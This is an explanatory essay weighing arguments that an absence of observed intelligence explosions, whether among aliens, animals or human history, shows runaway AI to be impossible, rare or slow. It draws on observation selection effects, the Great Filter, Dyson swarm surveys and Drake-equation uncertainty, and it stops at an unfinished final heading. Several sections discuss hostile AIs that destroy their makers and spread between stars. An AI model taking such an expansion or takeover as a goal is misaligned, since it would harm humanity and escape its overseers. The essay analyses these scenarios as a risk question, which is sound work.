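# Arguments that an intelligence explosion should already have occurred, and their weaknesses

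## What these arguments claim and what they need in order to work

An intelligence explosion is a process in which a system's improvements to its own intelligence make further improvements come faster, until the system far exceeds human ability. Most discussion of the idea concerns artificial intelligence. An AI that designs better AI might become a runaway AI, meaning one that has gone through an intelligence explosion and that people no longer limit. Some critics argue that if intelligence could improve itself without limit, some alien civilisation, animal lineage or human society would have done it already. Animals with brains have lived on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and intelligent life may have existed elsewhere for longer, yet nobody has seen an intelligence explosion. The critics conclude that such explosions are impossible, or very rare, or much slower than the word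 "explosion" suggests.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) collected well-known technologists' opinions on the singularity, a common, looser name for an intelligence explosion. T.J. Rodgers, the founder of the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, gave the reasoning in one line, comparing the event to extraterrestrial life: "if it were there, we would have seen it by now." The web page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a list of objections with short replies, includes his remark and answers, "Not true." Neither side gives a reason. Rodgers's inference is an argument from absence, which concludes that something is impossible, rare or slow because nobody has observed it. Such arguments vary enormously in strength. A glance around a kitchen can provide excellent evidence that it contains no elephant but no evidence about whether it contains bacteria.

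Critics apply the same reasoning to AI research itself. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that the hypothesis has gone sixty years without empirical validation, because no AI architecture has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human help. In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* But AI research is a single trial that is still running. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, cautions that gains over a few generations do not necessarily lead to sustained acceleration. Evidence from finished trials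 has to come from outside AI research, from aliens, animals and human history.

### Good's definition and three different conclusions

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow.

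Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that a machine more intelligent than people is also better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, its successor will therefore be more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning applies to the successor and each later machine, provided that each one does what it is capable of. Chalmers suggests that a machine counts as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

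He makes all of this conditional on no "defeater" intervening. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or a deliberate ban. This condition matters for arguments from absence because a universe in which explosions are possible but a defeater always prevents them would look, from outside, much like one in which they are impossible.

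Good's definition sets no time limit and does not cover what the machine does afterwards. People who argue from absence can therefore conclude that an explosion cannot happen, that it would be slow, or that its product would not spread, and they often shift between these conclusions.

Anyone who holds that an intelligence explosion cannot happen must hold that improvement runs out. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explains this with a nuclear pile in which each neutron produces an average of k new neutrons. If k is below 1, the chain reaction dies out, and Yudkowsky calls the corresponding future for AI an "intelligence fizzle". In his sketch of that position, an AI that puts w units of cognitive work into improving itself gets a return of only log(w). With natural logarithms, a million units of work return about 13.8 units. Adding those to the original million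 raises the return by only about 0.00001, so progress stops almost immediately.

A self-sustaining reaction can still grow slowly. In the first man-made critical reaction, at the University of Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out with a delay. Had the pile reached the same k on its prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the corresponding quantity for AI, which he calls the generation time, is pivotal and neglected. It is the time needed to go once round the feedback loop. Even growth that outpaces any exponential becomes infinite at a finite date only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

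Chalmers gives the example of a machine that needs two years of its own working time to build a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If each successor does the same, the first generation takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. If physics set no limits, an infinite number of generations would fit into four years. If intelligence still rose by 10% per generation but speed stayed constant, every generation would take two years, and a hundredfold gain in intelligence would take about 97 years. Both sequences fit Good's description, but only the accelerating one resembles what GovAI means by an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress take months or less.

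Someone could also accept that an intelligence explosion would be fast but deny that the resulting system would spread. A superintelligent system might stay on its home planet, destroy itself, or have no use for other stars. An expanding civilisation is a civilisation, or the AI that replaced it, that spreads from star to star and changes what it occupies. Seeing none is compatible with any number of explosions that stayed local.

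Which of these conclusions sceptics could support depends on the record they use. A record covering billions of years cannot distinguish an explosion that takes a week from one that takes a century, because both are nearly instantaneous on that scale. A few thousand years of written history might be enough to rule out a sudden explosion among humans but too short to reveal a very gradual one.

### How much silence proves

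The weight of an absence depends on how surprising it would be if explosions did happen. Let N be the number of past chances for an intelligence explosion, p the probability that any one chance led to an explosion, and d the probability that we would notice an explosion that had occurred. The expected number of sightings is then N × p × d. The probability that a single chance produces no sighting is 1 − pd. For N independent chances it is (1 − pd) multiplied by itself N times, and when pd is small this comes very close to

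P(no sightings) ≈ e^(−N × p × d).

If explosions never happen, the probability of seeing none is 1, ignoring false alarms. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. This ratio determines how much the observation should change our beliefs about which hypothesis is true.

If there have been a thousand chances for an intelligence explosion, each with a one in a thousand probability of causing one, and we would notice only one explosion in a hundred, the expected number of sightings is 0.01. The probability of seeing none is e^(−0.01), or about 99%. Seeing none is therefore almost no evidence against explosions happening at this rate, and someone who began 50% confident that they do should drop only to 49.8%.

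If there are still a thousand chances, but p rises to one in a hundred and we would notice half of all explosions, the expected number of sightings is 5. The probability of seeing none falls to e^(−5), about 0.7%, which is roughly 148 times less likely than if explosions never happen. The person who began at 50% should drop below 1%, and even someone who began at 95% should end near 11%.

The silence is the same in both cases, but the expected number of sightings, N × p × d, is different. Silence constrains only this product, so a small N, a small p or a small d would explain it equally well. We therefore cannot conclude from silence alone that explosions are impossible. They are possible if p is anything above zero, and if p is so low that we should expect only 0.01 sightings, we would almost certainly see none. Silence can only set an upper limit. An expected number of sightings above 3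 is hard to defend, for instance, because the chance of seeing none would then be less than about 5% (e^(−3)). With a thousand chances and certain detection, that puts p below about three in a thousand.

The formula also assumes that the chances are independent. If one shared obstacle stopped all thousand, they are closer to one trial than to a thousand, and the upper limit on p is much weaker in any case without that obstacle.

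### Four questions for every case

Applying this to aliens, animals or people means answering four questions.

- **How many chances were there?** The count depends on what could have exploded. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, has argued from the record of people and civilisations, and that record might contain billions of chances (every person who ever lived), some dozens (every civilisation) or one (the species).
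- **Would the result be visible?** An explosion that remakes galaxies and one that ends in a buried computer have very different values of d. Distance matters as well, because light and spacecraft from a remote event may not have reached us yet.
- **Could we be here to see it?** If an explosion nearby would have prevented our existence, we were bound to find that none had occurred, however common they are.
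- **Is the past case like AI?** Silence limits the value of p for the systems that had the chance. Carrying that limit over to AI takes a separate premise, namely that whatever held those systems back would hold AI back too.

The last of these limits how strong the whole argument can be, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a sceptic proves that p was below one in a thousand for some past case. A listener thinks it 30% likely that AI faces the same obstacle, and had otherwise put the probability of an AI intelligence explosion at 40%. Her new estimate is 0.3 × 0.001 plus 0.7 × 0.4, or about 28%. To lower it much further, the sceptic needs evidence that AI resembles the past case, because more evidence about the past case itself will hardly change it. Yudkowsky gives one reason to doubt that AI resembles human history: people gained from agriculture, science and computers but couldn't put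 the gains into larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could put its gains into its own hardware and algorithms. A sceptic has to show either that this difference is unimportant or that it favours the sceptical side.

### Reasoning from the fact that we exist

The question of whether we could be here to see an explosion requires more theory than the others. It concerns an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because nobody can observe a situation that contains no observers. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, study this effect in evolution. Evolution is a pure case because every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence arose on its own planet, whether intelligence arises on most planets with life or on almost none.

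Correcting for such a bias requires a rule for treating one's own existence as evidence. The two leading rules in philosophy conflict. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were a random sample from the actual observers in one's reference class, which might be all intelligent beings, all humans, or only creatures with one's own memories. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), one's existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's situation they imply.

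Shulman and Bostrom compare the two with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see into another room. You know all this, and then you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, you start by giving heads a probability of one half, because on either result every member of the class is in your position of not knowing the room number. You then discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin fell heads, but only 1% of people are if it fell tails. The discovery is therefore a hundred times more probable on heads, and your confidence in heads should rise to 100/101, about 99%. This answer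 depends on the choice of reference class. If the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the discovery is certain on either result and the probability of heads stays at one half.

Under SIA, tails is a hundred times more likely than heads before you learn your room number, because it puts a thousand people in your situation instead of ten. Learning that you are in one of rooms 1 to 10 favours heads by the same factor, so the two shifts cancel and you finish at even odds. The reference class no longer matters, so long as it includes everyone whose situation is indistinguishable from yours. Enlarging the class makes a hypothesis more probable by adding members, but makes it less probable by the same factor because your own observations become a smaller share of the class.

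Both rules have problems. SSA's answers depend on the choice of reference class. SIA can yield very strong conclusions from almost no evidence. For example, anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in one. Shulman and Bostrom consider the dispute unsettled and recommend working out the consequences of both rules.

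The choice between SSA and SIA can decide whether a quiet sky counts as evidence. Suppose that if intelligence explosions never happen, observers evolve on a thousand planets and all see a quiet sky. If explosions are common, expanding AIs occupy 990 of those planets before anyone evolves there, and observers on the other ten also see a quiet sky. Under SSA the quiet sky is no evidence, because all observers see one on either hypothesis. Under SIA it favours the hypothesis of no explosions by a factor of a hundred, because that hypothesis implies a hundred times as many planets with observers in our position. If observers instead evolve on the 990 planets in time to watch the expansion arrive, only 1% of observers see a quiet sky when explosions are common, and SSA gives the factor of a hundred too. Under SSA, the strength of the evidence therefore depends on whether an explosion prevents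 observers from arising or reaches them after they have arisen.

### The Great Filter

The largest absence that people making these arguments can point to is that of visible life beyond Earth, which is usually discussed using a framework from the economist Robin Hanson. *The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to life that spreads across the universe: the right kind of star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present position, and a "colonization explosion". This last step is an expansion through space, which an intelligence explosion might or might not cause. Nothing we can see appears to have completed all nine steps, so Hanson infers that at least one must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is his name for whatever stops nearly all dead matter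 from becoming life that spreads visibly through space.

Hanson's technical appendix contains a calculation close to N × p × d. He adds up the expected number of near-light-speed expansions that would have reached us by a million years ago, from every place and time where they could have started. Since we see none, he considers it highly probable that the total is not much more than one. The visible universe holds about 10^22 stars, so if the chance of starting an expansion has been steady over time, the chance per star cannot be much more than one in 10^22. Hanson points out that eleven steps would be enough to produce a filter of this size if, on average, one candidate in a hundred got past each, so no single step has to be extremely unlikely.

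The filter is early if humanity has already passed it and late if it lies ahead. An early filter might be the origin of life or the step to complex cells. A late one would stop civilisations at about our stage from spreading, and Hanson mentions nuclear war and ecological collapse as candidates. His best-known inference is that, because the total difficulty of the steps is fixed, the easier the steps behind us were, the harder the ones ahead must be, so discovering independent life on another planet would probably be bad news for human prospects.

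An argument about AI depends on the probability of one stretch of this path, from a civilisation able to build computers to a runaway AI that spreads, but the quiet sky limits only the probability of the whole path. If the filter is early, very few civilisations ever built computers, and N for runaway AI is small. If it is late, N may be large, and we have to ask what stopped those civilisations.

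## The empty sky as evidence against runaway AI

Hanson rejected the idea that an AI that destroys its makers could be a late filter. Gregory Lewis, in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, quotes a blog post in which Hanson puts a substantial chance on some disaster that would keep humanity from making visible use of the resources in space. Hanson adds in a parenthesis that "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible." Unlike a nuclear war, which leaves a dead planet, a hostile AI is still there after it kills its makers and can spread in their place.

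"UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human flourishing. Lewis reasons that such an AI is a kind of expanding life, so Hanson's filter must have stopped it too. If many civilisations reached our stage and hostile AI then destroyed most of them, we should see those AIs spreading, or they should have reached us already. It is therefore hard to believe both that the filter lies ahead and that hostile AI is the main threat to humanity. Someone confident of a late filter should worry less about AI, because whatever stopped all those civilisations was not an expanding AI, while believing that AI is the main threat implies that hardly any civilisations got as far as we have. Lewis does not infer that AI is safe, because the sky would also be silent if only one planet in a googol (10^100) produced intelligent life, which then had only a one in ten chance of getting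 through an intelligence explosion safely.

A more ambitious version uses the silence to predict what will happen on Earth. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, an online essay, combines the rule of thumb that steady trends usually continue, taken from the blogger Scott Alexander and others, with the Copernican principle that humanity is not special. The essay argues that if AI keeps growing in power, it will eventually do things to planets and stars that distant astronomers could see, such as making a star suddenly dim or vanish. If humanity is typical, this has already happened in countless places. According to the essay, our local group of galaxies contains over a trillion stars, many as old as the Sun, and is only about 20 million light years across, so an expansion that began there even fairly recently should have reached us. Since none has, either we are unique or the trend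 stops. The essay favours a stop, before human energy use has grown by another five to seven orders of magnitude. It does not identify what would stop the trend and allows that it could be self-destruction.

To get from an empty sky to the improbability of runaway AI, one needs all of the following premises:

- Many civilisations able to build AI arose early enough, and near enough, to affect what we see.
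- If intelligence explosions are possible, a fair share of those civilisations had one.
- The resulting AIs could travel between stars, and at least some of them did.
- We would be here to notice, and would recognise what we saw.
- Civilisations without runaway AI would have stayed out of sight.

People who make the argument usually leave the last premise unstated. Without it, the silence is evidence against expanding civilisations in general rather than against AI specifically.

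### Could an AI spread between the stars?

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, examined whether a civilisation could send probes to other galaxies as well as other stars. They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build, without predicting when. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce and control any process that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task people can.

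Armstrong and Sandberg's probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from local materials. They chose a mass of 30 grams for the replicator, including an AI and manipulator arms. Their upper bound was 500 tons, the replicator mass in an engineer's 1980 design for a self-copying space probe. For comparison, an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, accelerates the probe, so it needs rockets only to slow down at its destination. To stop a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light, a fission rocket needs a launch mass of about 35 tons. A fusion rocket can stop it from 80% of the speed of light with a launch mass of 15 tons, and an antimatter rocket can stop it from 99% with 5 kilograms.

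The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star. The builders take Mercury apart for material, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. They use a tenth of the power to launch material off the planet and turn half of that material into new collectors, which five years later send back power for more mining. Because the growth is exponential, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years, but most of the material is removed in the last four.

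If the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and the launcher wastes half of that, fusion, the most energy-intensive option, needs six hours of sunlight to send two probes to each of 762 million galaxies. The fission version reaches 116 million galaxies and needs about half an hour. With 500-ton replicators, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

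Armstrong and Sandberg then reversed the calculation to count the galaxies from which such probes could have reached us. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have come from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number is 388 million. Counting these galaxies greatly increases the number of past chances. If the probes work and we would notice them, the limit of about 3 expected sightings allows at most about 1.2 such expansions per million galaxies by two billion years ago. This ignores the possibility that an earlier arrival would have prevented our existence.

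The design depends most on the density of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets. If large dust grains were ten times as common as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, going beyond our local group would be difficult. Even then, earlier estimates suggest that ships far slower than light could settle the Milky Way in 50 million to a billion years. Motive is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because expansion doesn't require a whole civilisation to agree, only one faction that wants to colonise or to escape the others.

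Anyone who believes that civilisations are common must accept that something surprising explains the empty sky, and one possibility is that interstellar expansion is harder than it seems. The silence should therefore make them less confident that interstellar probes would work, as well as less confident in runaway AI. Someone who was 95% sure of the probes before considering this evidence should be less sure afterwards.

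Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also does not require an intelligence explosion. It requires an AI that can run a mine and a factory without help, so a civilisation that automated its industry but never produced anything smarter than its own engineers could carry it out.

### What astronomers have looked for

We could notice an expanding civilisation even if it had not reached Earth. Any machinery that runs on starlight must release that energy as heat, so a galaxy full of Dyson swarms would be dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Astronomers call a civilisation that uses the power of an entire galaxy Type III, on a scale that Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964.

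Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, looked for waste heat from civilisations in about 100,000 galaxies, using data from the infrared space telescope WISE. They found no galaxy in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into heat, and only 50 bright enough in the infrared for the figure to exceed 50%. Ordinary dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so those 50 are not detections, and the survey could exclude only civilisations that use most of a galaxy's light.

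In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the heat of dust from the heat of Dyson swarms. They took the brightness of 129 nearby galaxies at 24 wavelengths and fitted a model that included stars, gas, dust, black holes and swarms. A galaxy's visible and ultraviolet light indicates how much heat its dust should give off, so any excess could come from a swarm. They tested the method on 1,419 versions of the data, most with artificial swarms added, and could detect swarms covering as little as 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars. None of the 129 real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. This put a 95% upper limit of 2.6% on the share of galaxies with swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight. The search is more sensitive than the larger survey, which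 could detect only civilisations that use nearly all of their galaxy's starlight, but its sample is too small to rule out a couple of civilisations per hundred galaxies that use a moderate share.

Curtis and colleagues also review two searches that could have missed some civilisations. In 2016 Brian Lacki searched about three million galaxies and found none that were completely enclosed and very cold, but the search would not have detected a civilisation that left some stars uncovered. In 2026 Huang and colleagues limited waste heat to between 1.7% and 2.9% of a typical galaxy's starlight in a sample of about 20,000. They had first removed every galaxy whose infrared colours resembled intense star formation or an active black hole, which could also have removed a Type III civilisation. *Slysh haloes* (2026) argues that computers built to get the most from a limited energy supply would give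 off much colder heat, at submillimetre wavelengths, between infrared and microwaves. An AI using such computers could therefore be missing from the infrared surveys without having tried to hide.

Searches within the Milky Way look for swarms around individual stars. Dedicated surveys have screened far more than the tens of thousands of candidates claimed in a reply to the Copernican essay. *Project Hephaistos*, by Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), reports that the team had already analysed more than 100 million stars. In the most favourable case, that search showed that at most about one star in 100,000 has a swarm. The team then examined about five million stars within 300 parsecs, or roughly a thousand light years, for swarms that cover at least a tenth of a star. About 320,000 had usable measurements in both of the relevant infrared bands. The team compared these with 220,745 simulated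 combinations of star and swarm, kept about 11,000 good matches, and then removed those with dust clouds, weak signals or confused images. Seven candidates remained, all small red stars. Later work on the spectra added three more.

Follow-up observations point to background galaxies as the explanation for most of the ten candidates. WISE has low resolution at these wavelengths, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can look like heat from the star itself. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, traced the heat of candidate G to a distant galaxy with an active black hole. They found strong evidence of background galaxies for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and ambiguous signs for H and J. They saw no obvious contamination in D, E, F or I. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project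 Hephaistos*, then examined D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a galaxy within about one arcsecond of each star, which accounts for the heat. F and I still have no identified contaminant, but neither did D and E before the Webb observations.

### Silence counts against everything that spreads

No conspicuous engineering is visible in the sky, whether built by AI or by anything else. Suppose that many civilisations arose before ours. Some might have built a friendly AI, which serves its makers' interests, some a hostile one, and others might have stopped at factory automation. All of them could have launched probes, and a galaxy full of probe swarms would look much the same from Earth whichever civilisation built them. The easiest explanation for seeing no swarms is that the civilisations never existed.

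One critic replied that *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* cherry-picks its evidence. The essay concludes from the absence of alien AIs that AI growth must stop, but still assumes that alien civilisations are common. No civilisation that survived its AI has reached us either, which is an equally good reason to drop that assumption. The essayist responded that humanity would then be special, which would need explaining. It would, but the explanation could lie in the origin of life and have nothing to do with AI.

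Lewis's narrower claim is sound: hostile AI is a poor explanation for the silence. But a danger can be serious without explaining anything about the sky, and few people who fear AI ever used it for this purpose. When commenters on Lewis's essay tried to name writers who had, they came up with little beyond lists of possible solutions to the Fermi paradox. (The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that alien civilisations are common and the absence of any sign of them.)

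Hostile AI might nevertheless be easier to see than friendly AI, which would make the empty sky stronger evidence against the hostile kind. Internet forum users debated this idea in 2013. A friendly AI must look after its makers and perhaps avoid inhabited planets, while an AI that pursues only its own growth can use all the matter it finds. The latter should therefore spread faster and win any contest between the two. A friendly AI might also have noticed Earth and left us alone, which a hostile one would not have done.

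A friendly AI would expand at nearly the same speed as a hostile one, because most star systems probably have nobody in them to protect, and sparing the few that do would barely slow it. Even at 1% of the speed of light, it could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years. It would also have good reasons to expand, since its makers could use the resources and a hostile rival might otherwise take them. If it left our solar system alone, it could still enclose thousands of other stars, and we would see the heat. An AI that is friendly to its own makers could also be as dangerous to humans as any other.

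There is still a small asymmetry between AIs that their makers control and AIs with accidental goals. Creatures that evolved in groups might value restraint or respect for others' territory, and might pass those values to an AI they controlled. An AI with accidental goals is less likely to have them. So silence should shift belief slightly towards controlled AIs, but only if most of them stay at home. If nearly all AIs of both kinds spread, a better explanation for the silence is that neither kind exists nearby. The person who proposed the asymmetry accepted this after discussion.

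### We may be the first within reach

How surprising is it that nobody else is there? Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that it should hardly surprise us. They start from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way as a product of seven factors:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets per system with planets. f_l is the fraction of those habitable planets on which life begins, f_i the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence develops, and f_c the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each term. Sandberg and colleagues object that this treats the guesses as certain,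 and demonstrate the effect with a toy model.

Suppose nine factors determine the chance of intelligent life at a star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the combined chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability of it having none is about 4 in 10^44. But drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time. A few low draws are not unusual, and they make the product tiny. The average number of civilisations is still 100 because a minority of the simulated galaxies are very crowded.

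They did the same with real estimates in two ways. First, they picked a published value for each factor at random, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The result was below one civilisation per galaxy in 30% of cases, and in 10% it was so low that we would be alone in the observable universe. Second, they used their own assessment of what scientists know. The origin of life is the most uncertain factor, because nobody knows how improbable the necessary chemistry is. They gave the number of times that life starts on a habitable planet a generous median of one, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean was 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median was 0.32. The probability that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

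These probabilities do not yet account for observations of the sky, which raise them by different amounts. Finding nothing around 1,000 stars raises the 52% only to 53%. The survey of 100,000 galaxies raises it to 66%, assuming that Type III civilisations have an even chance of being possible and that 1% of civilisations would reach Type III. If we observe that nobody ever settled our part of the galaxy, the figure rises to 99.6%, and the chance of being alone in the observable universe rises to 85%. The absence of settlers is therefore much stronger evidence than the telescope searches, provided that interstellar settlement is feasible.

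The method also shows that the silence should lower our estimates most for the factors that are most uncertain. The median for the origin of life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, whereas the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is mainly evidence that life is rare and tells us very little about the fate of civilisations like ours. An argument about runaway AI needs evidence about what happens to such civilisations.

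Sandberg and colleagues' results depend heavily on how wide they made their uncertainty ranges. Their spread of 50 orders of magnitude for the origin of life is a judgement, although their main result holds up well when they vary the other inputs. With every other factor at its most optimistic published value, the chance of being alone in the galaxy is still 41%. Their conclusion about which factors explain the silence is more fragile. They say it would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if f_c, which they varied only between 1% and 100%, were radically uncertain. Someone who suspects that almost all intelligent species fail before becoming detectable would reject that range, and would then find the silence more informative about the future. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel have shown that correlations between factors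 could also matter, though Sandberg and colleagues found only modest effects in the two cases they tried. Anyone who accepts SIA would also start out giving more credence to a crowded universe.

Adding millions of galaxies makes it harder to believe that we are first, as Armstrong and Sandberg had argued, but only slightly harder if the uncertainty is this wide. In the later calculation, going from one galaxy to the whole observable universe multiplies the number of places by about ten billion but lowers the chance of being alone only from 52% to 38%.

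The empty sky is weaker evidence against runaway AI if there may have been no earlier civilisations to produce it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no civilisation arose before us within range and a 30% chance that 1,000 did. Suppose also that, if intelligence explosions are possible, each civilisation had an independent 10% chance of producing one that we would see. The chance that 1,000 civilisations produced none is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, which is practically zero. The probability of silence if explosions are possible is therefore about 70%, almost exactly the chance that there were no earlier civilisations. If explosions are impossible and civilisations don't spread visibly in any other way, silence is certain. Someone who began with a 50% belief that explosions are possible should lower it to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or about 41%.

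Assuming more numerous aliens or more visible AIs would hardly change this, because the 70% chance of an empty neighbourhood limits how far the belief can fall. If that chance were 38%, the belief could fall to about 28%. Only someone nearly certain that other civilisations existed can draw a strong conclusion from the silence.

Even the drop to 41% depends on the assumption that civilisations without runaway AI never spread. If each of them had a 10% chance of spreading visibly, silence would be equally probable whether or not explosions were possible, and the belief would stay at 50%. At 1% each, the probability that all 1,000 stayed quiet is about 0.00004, so the belief still barely changes. The sceptic therefore has to argue that expansion is almost impossible without an intelligence explosion and fairly likely with one. That is hard to defend, because the probes Armstrong and Sandberg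 describe need only automation.

### The filter is early, or AI is hard

Armstrong summarised the argument in 2014. A civilisation with AI could easily colonise the universe, so the filter must strike before a civilisation develops AI. If AI is easy to build, we could already have built it or be about to, which leaves almost no time for the filter to strike us. The filter must therefore lie in our past, unless AI is hard to build.

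The silence does not favour "AI is hard" over an early filter, though sceptics about runaway AI can accept this reasoning and still choose "AI is hard". The wide uncertainty about how life begins gives some reason to prefer the early filter. If the filter is early, the silence is compatible with any view of how an intelligence explosion would go.

A commenter proposed a third option, that AI might be only moderately hard, perhaps 50 years away, and that civilisations might tend to destroy themselves just before they develop it. Humanity would then probably die out within those 50 years, from a cause other than AI. To explain the silence, the disaster would have to destroy nearly every civilisation within a very short period of its history. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that as little as a few decades could pass between acquiring dangerous technologies and launching the probes. The cause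 would presumably be some other technology, and it would have to come just before advanced AI almost everywhere, even though civilisations could make their discoveries in different orders.

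## Whether fast expansion would leave anyone to see it

Sceptics who argue from the empty sky assume that we would notice an expanding AI before it reached us. If it travelled almost as fast as light, we would have hardly any time to notice it. Light from the far side of the Milky Way takes up to 100,000 years to get here, and probes launched from there at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive only about a century after the light from their launch. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed from a galaxy a billion light years away would arrive about ten million years after the light from their launch, which is still a short time compared with the billions of years in which an expansion could have begun.

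A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* objected to Lewis that civilisations arise only on worlds that nobody has yet used up, so every young civilisation is somewhere that no expanding AI has reached. If the AIs move at nearly the speed of light, their light has probably not reached it either. Every civilisation in the universe could go through an intelligence explosion, and each new one would still see no sign of the earlier ones. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021), in *Once we can see them, it’s too late*, describes the same effect in terms of a growing sphere, which we could detect only between the arrival of its first light and the arrival of the sphere itself. He credits the idea to a comment Daniel Varga left on his blog in 2008.

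### How much of the evidence disappears

The size of the effect depends on speed. Suppose that space does not expand and that intelligence explosions start at a constant rate everywhere, each sending out a front at speed v. Our past light cone is the set of all places and times from which light has had time to reach us. An explosion that happened a time t ago is in it if it began within a distance ct, where c is the speed of light. Its front has already reached us if it began within the shorter distance vt. The two distances define spheres with volumes of (4π/3)(ct)³ and (4π/3)(vt)³, so the share of visible explosions whose fronts would already be here is

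(vt)³ / (ct)³ = (v/c)³.

The time t cancels, so the share is the same for explosions of every age and for all of them together. It is 12.5% if the front expands at half the speed of light, 73% at 90% and 97% at 99%. If an arriving front prevents civilisations like ours from arising, we could never have observed those cases.

Real space does expand, but Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, shows that this leaves the share unchanged, because it affects the distances covered by light and by the front in the same proportion. The starting rate can also vary over time. Olson, a physicist, derives a formula for the chance of seeing at least one expanding civilisation from an untouched galaxy, if they already occupy a share h of the universe:

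P(seeing at least one) = 1 − (1 − h)^((c/v)³ − 1).

The table applies it to a half-occupied universe. Three of the speeds (50%, 80% and 99% of light speed) come from the fission, fusion and antimatter probes that Armstrong and Sandberg designed.

| Speed of the front, as a share of light speed | Visible explosions whose front would already be here | Chance of seeing at least one if half the universe is occupied |
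|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 99% |
| 80% | 51% | 48% |
| 90% | 73% | 23% |
| 99% | 97% | 2% |

Both calculations assume that the front never slows or stops, that nobody survives its arrival, and that we would recognise any occupied region whose light has reached us. The last assumption is optimistic, because most of the volume in our past light cone is billions of light years away, far beyond the galaxies that astronomers have searched for waste heat. A delay between the front's arrival and any visible change would also make detection harder, though Olson calculates that a delay of 100 million years would have little effect.

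In the earlier example, with five expected sightings, the probability of an empty sky was only 0.7%. Suppose these are five expected explosions in our past light cone, and that no expansion front has reached us. If the fronts travel at half the speed of light, the probability of an empty sky rises only to 1.3%. At 99% of the speed of light it is 86%, so the empty sky provides almost no evidence. The objection therefore works only if expansion is very fast.

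### Our late date is still evidence

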